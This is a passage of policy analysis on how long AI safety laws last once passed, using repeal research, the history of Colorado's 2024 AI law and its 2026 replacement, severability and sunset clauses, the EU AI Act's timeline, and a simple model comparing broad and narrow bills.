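Research on repeals points the other way. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark US laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed any of their provisions. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), Ragusa reports that laws passed under divided government were more durable, although the difference appeared only over a long enough period. Both findings can be true, because a law that both parties helped to write may contain provisions each wants to adjust, even if neither wants to scrap the law.

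Ragusa found that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell. Divided government after enactment reduced the risk by an estimated 25%, and it was 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber.

Larger laws were more likely to lose at least one provision. In August 2010, Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of that year's health care law if Republicans won only the House. Congress did repeal one in 2011, a rule on tax forms. Ragusa attributed the high estimate mainly to the law's size, which he guessed at 1,300 provisions. If all of them had faced the same independent risk, the chance of losing any particular one would have been about 1 in 1,800. Opponents don't choose their targets at random, so a disputed audit duty is more likely to be repealed than a definition. Still,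 a broad law can lose provisions more often than a narrow one even if its safety provisions are no more likely to be repealed.

Congress rarely repeals major laws outright. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, fewer than one a year. Repeals were more common when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015).

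Smaller changes are much more common. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, citing a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, said in a Niskanen Center interview that a federal program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programs would last ten years intact. Duties on companies may be more fragile, because many federal programs pay people or organisations, who then have a reason to defend them.

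Patashnik's book, *Reforms at Risk*, uses six case studies to examine reforms that benefit the general public but lack powerful interest groups behind them. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), these reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, shows how a law can also gain defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and the program became a great political success.

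Safety provisions for AI don't create such obvious winners. A company that pays for a required test will notice the cost, but someone the test saves from harm will probably never know it. Some provisions could still build support, but only if they take effect. Auditors would want to keep an audit requirement that brings them business, and a company that has already paid to comply may not want its rivals to avoid the same cost.

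A study of US state referendums casts some doubt on this explanation. It compares more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or failed since 1900. According to *How long do policy changes matter?*, a summary by the study's author, just under 80% of those that passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. The author found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. Policies seem to last because people stop paying attention to them.

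The findings are less encouraging for AI laws than the 80% figure suggests. Policies that affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote were less likely to last, and there was some evidence that the same was true of policies legislators could easily weaken or strengthen. AI rules are likely to keep attracting attention, and legislators can weaken them by raising a threshold or lowering a fine.

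### Colorado from 2024 to 2026

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, required organisations that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to manage the risk of discrimination, review their systems every year and offer people an appeal. Developers had to give these organisations documentation and report significant discrimination risks to the attorney general. The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

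Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May 2024 but warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes before the law was due to take effect in February 2026. His administration had wanted a task force instead, while the attorney general's office worried that the bill had too few safeguards. MultiState pointed out that the late start gave lawmakers two legislative sessions to revise the law.

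Less than a month later, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI, put more of the burden on developers than on small businesses using their products, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact.

Colorado lawmakers couldn't agree on how to amend the state's AI law. In April 2025, Rodriguez introduced a bill that would have removed the duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination (McDermott Will & Emery, *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, 2025). A week later he moved to kill the bill himself, and a committee agreed by five votes to two (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2025).

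The following night, House Democrats tried to revive a plan to delay the law, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025). Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the repair bill, helped stop them by discussing amendments until midnight. She argued that people would work harder on a compromise if the law was not delayed, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*.

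Polis put the law back on the agenda in August, at a special session called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A bill to repeal it failed in committee 2–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's records. Talks on a rewrite also broke down, and Rodriguez blamed the tech industry, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado Senate votes to delay AI law* (2025). Legislators instead delayed the start date to 30 June 2026.

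The AI company xAI then challenged the law in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Rodriguez and other legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

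The court order may have made the old law's supporters more willing to settle, but it came only four days before the new bill. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the changes followed a bipartisan committee's recommendations, which means much of the work must have been done before the order.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
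| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Information for people affected | Notice that AI is involved, and the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, including the AI's part in it | Notice, and a plain description of an unfavourable decision and the technology's part in it, within 30 days |
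| Challenging a decision | An appeal | Human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general | Required from developers | Not required |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. But the new law adds a requirement that courts divide fault between the developer and the organisation using the tool, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts immediately. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

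The new law also defers to rules for specific industries. It exempts medical devices overseen by the federal regulator and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms, except when they use AI in employment decisions.

The repeal doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties began on 30 June 2026 and would last six months. In practice they didn't matter, because the attorney general had said he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

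### Did Colorado only move the dispute?

Governors in other states blocked AI bills with heavy duties. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one, but only because he expected legislators to change the duties. The dispute continued after enactment, and the heaviest duties were removed before they took effect.

Enactment also changed the default. Before May 2024, opponents could keep Colorado free of AI duties by blocking a bill, but afterwards the duties would begin unless legislators acted. Companies that wanted relief therefore needed a deal with Rodriguez, who could refuse a bad one. In some respects, the final law gave supporters more than the June 2024 letter had promised. The letter proposed sending people's appeals to the attorney general, whereas the new law lets them ask the organisation that made the decision for a human review. The law also kept advance notice, which the letter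 had proposed to drop.

In 2024, Rodriguez worked with James Maroney in Connecticut on identical bills for their two states, but only Colorado's passed. By May 2026, both states had new laws that rely largely on disclosure and don't require employers to assess the risks of their hiring software. Colorado seems to have gained little by passing its bill in 2024, except perhaps stronger rights for people who want to challenge a decision. The comparison is imperfect because Connecticut's legislators could learn from Colorado's difficulties.

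At the signing in 2026, Rodriguez called the old law "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Some arguments continue. The attorney general proposed rules to implement the new law on 11 August (Proskauer, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law. But a final vote of 34 to 1 suggests that legislators had settled most of their own dispute, unlike in 2024.

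### Severability, sunsets and staged start dates

A severability clause tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Suppose a law has five provisions, including a testing duty, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unconstitutional. With severability, the testing duty has a 90% chance of surviving. If one invalid provision brought down the whole law, the chance would be 59%.

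Colorado's 2026 law has no severability clause, but a general state statute requires courts to keep the valid parts of a law unless they depend on the invalid part. A severability clause does not stop legislators from weakening a law.

Severability can also break a logroll. In the earlier exchange of mandatory testing for research money, A gained 5 from the testing and lost 2 from the spending. If a court struck down only the testing, A would be left with a loss of 2. A might ask for an inseverability clause, which voids both parts if a court strikes down either one. State officials might want such a clause in a federal law that bans state AI rules and imposes federal duties in their place. Otherwise, a court could strike down the duties and leave the ban in effect.

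A sunset date ends a provision automatically unless legislators renew it. This changes the reversion point again, so supporters have to win a second vote to keep the provision. Suppose a permanent law has a 30% chance of passing and then a 5% chance of repeal each year. The chance that it passes and is still in force after ten years is 18%. A version with a sunset after five years might have a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of renewal. With the same annual risk of repeal, it would also have an 18% chance of being in force after ten years, but a better chance during the first five.

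Drafters can put an expiration date on a concession to industry instead of on companies' duties. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. That rule then expires, so the law will become stricter unless its opponents pass a new bill.

Staged start dates give regulators time to write rules and companies time to prepare. Colorado let the attorney general begin writing rules as soon as the 2026 law was signed, more than seven months before its main duties start. But opponents can use the same time to attack duties that have not yet gained any defenders. Maltzman and Shipan add that companies will hold back from investing in compliance if they expect legislators to rescind or revise a law. Those companies will then be unprepared as the date approaches, which strengthens their case for delay.

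A late start does the most damage to a law that already has determined opponents. Over ten years, a law with a 20% yearly risk of repeal would be in force for about 4.5 years on average if it took effect immediately. If it took effect two years later but faced the same risk from enactment, the average would fall to 2.7 years, a loss of 40%. With a 5% yearly risk, the same delay would reduce the average from 8 years to 6.1, a loss of 24%.

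### Frontier laws and the AI Act so far

The narrow frontier laws have survived so far. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no court or legislature appears to have removed its main duties. New York, however, weakened the RAISE Act to secure the governor's signature, removing its heaviest duties before they could be tested. Federal preemption still threatens both laws.

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is weak evidence of its durability. Its chance of lasting the first year would be 95% if its yearly risk of repeal were 5%, and still 80% if the risk were 20%. It may also have survived because it requires little of developers, who would have more reason to fight a law with stronger duties.

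Legislators have postponed some parts of the EU's broad AI Act but not others. The duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The high-risk duties for areas such as hiring were due to start that same day, but legislators moved them to December 2027.

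This is almost the opposite of what one would have expected from the 2023 negotiations. Disagreement over the model rules had nearly stopped the Act, while negotiators had agreed on the duties for high-risk systems by July 2023. So a provision that causes a bitter dispute can still last if legislators settle the dispute before they vote, which Colorado's legislators did not do.

The difference also has practical causes. The model rules affect few companies, while the high-risk duties affect many more and depended on technical standards that were late. A separate law on high-risk AI would have had the same problem with standards. The model rules survived inside a broad law, so a law's breadth alone doesn't make its safety provisions vulnerable.

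### Combining passage, strength and duration

A simple way to compare a broad law with a narrow one is to estimate how many serious incidents legislators can expect to prevent by proposing each. This estimate is the chance that the law passes, multiplied by the number of serious incidents it would prevent in a typical year, multiplied by the number of years it can be expected to stay in force if it passes.

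Splitting a bill can preserve its safety provisions or weaken them, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a dispute over copyright payments blocks a broad bill, and a narrower bill omits copyright but keeps most of the safety provisions. In the second, opponents will accept strict testing only in exchange for other parts of the broad bill, so the sponsors of a narrow bill have to weaken the tests.

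| | Chance of passing | Incidents prevented each year | Expected years in force | Expected incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, broad law | 20% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| First case, narrow law | 50% | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Second case, broad law | 40% | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Second case, narrow law | 60% | 3 | 8 | 14.4 |

In the first case, the narrow law prevents far more incidents than the broad law. Even if its chance of passing were only 25%, it would prevent 12 incidents on average, compared with 10 for the broad law. In the second case, the narrow law is more likely to pass and lasts longer, but it prevents so few incidents each year that its total is lower. It would need to prevent five a year to match the broad law.

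Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for a real bill, so small differences between the results mean little. The three numbers also affect each other. Making a duty stricter may lower its chance of passing and shorten its life, as the state bills suggest.

The formula also assumes that a law keeps its full strength until it ends. If legislators weaken the law before then, adding up each year's effect separately works better. A law that prevents ten incidents a year for two years and four a year for the next six prevents 44 in total, but counting all eight years at full strength would give 80. The total for Colorado's 2024 law would be close to zero, because legislators replaced its duties before they had any practical effect.

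Some of the benefit might have come without the law. In the referendum study, nearly 40% of the policies that narrowly failed were in place a century later anyway. If a similar AI law would have passed three years later, the first law should get credit only for those three years and for any lasting difference in its terms. Connecticut's experience suggests that the lasting difference in Colorado is small.
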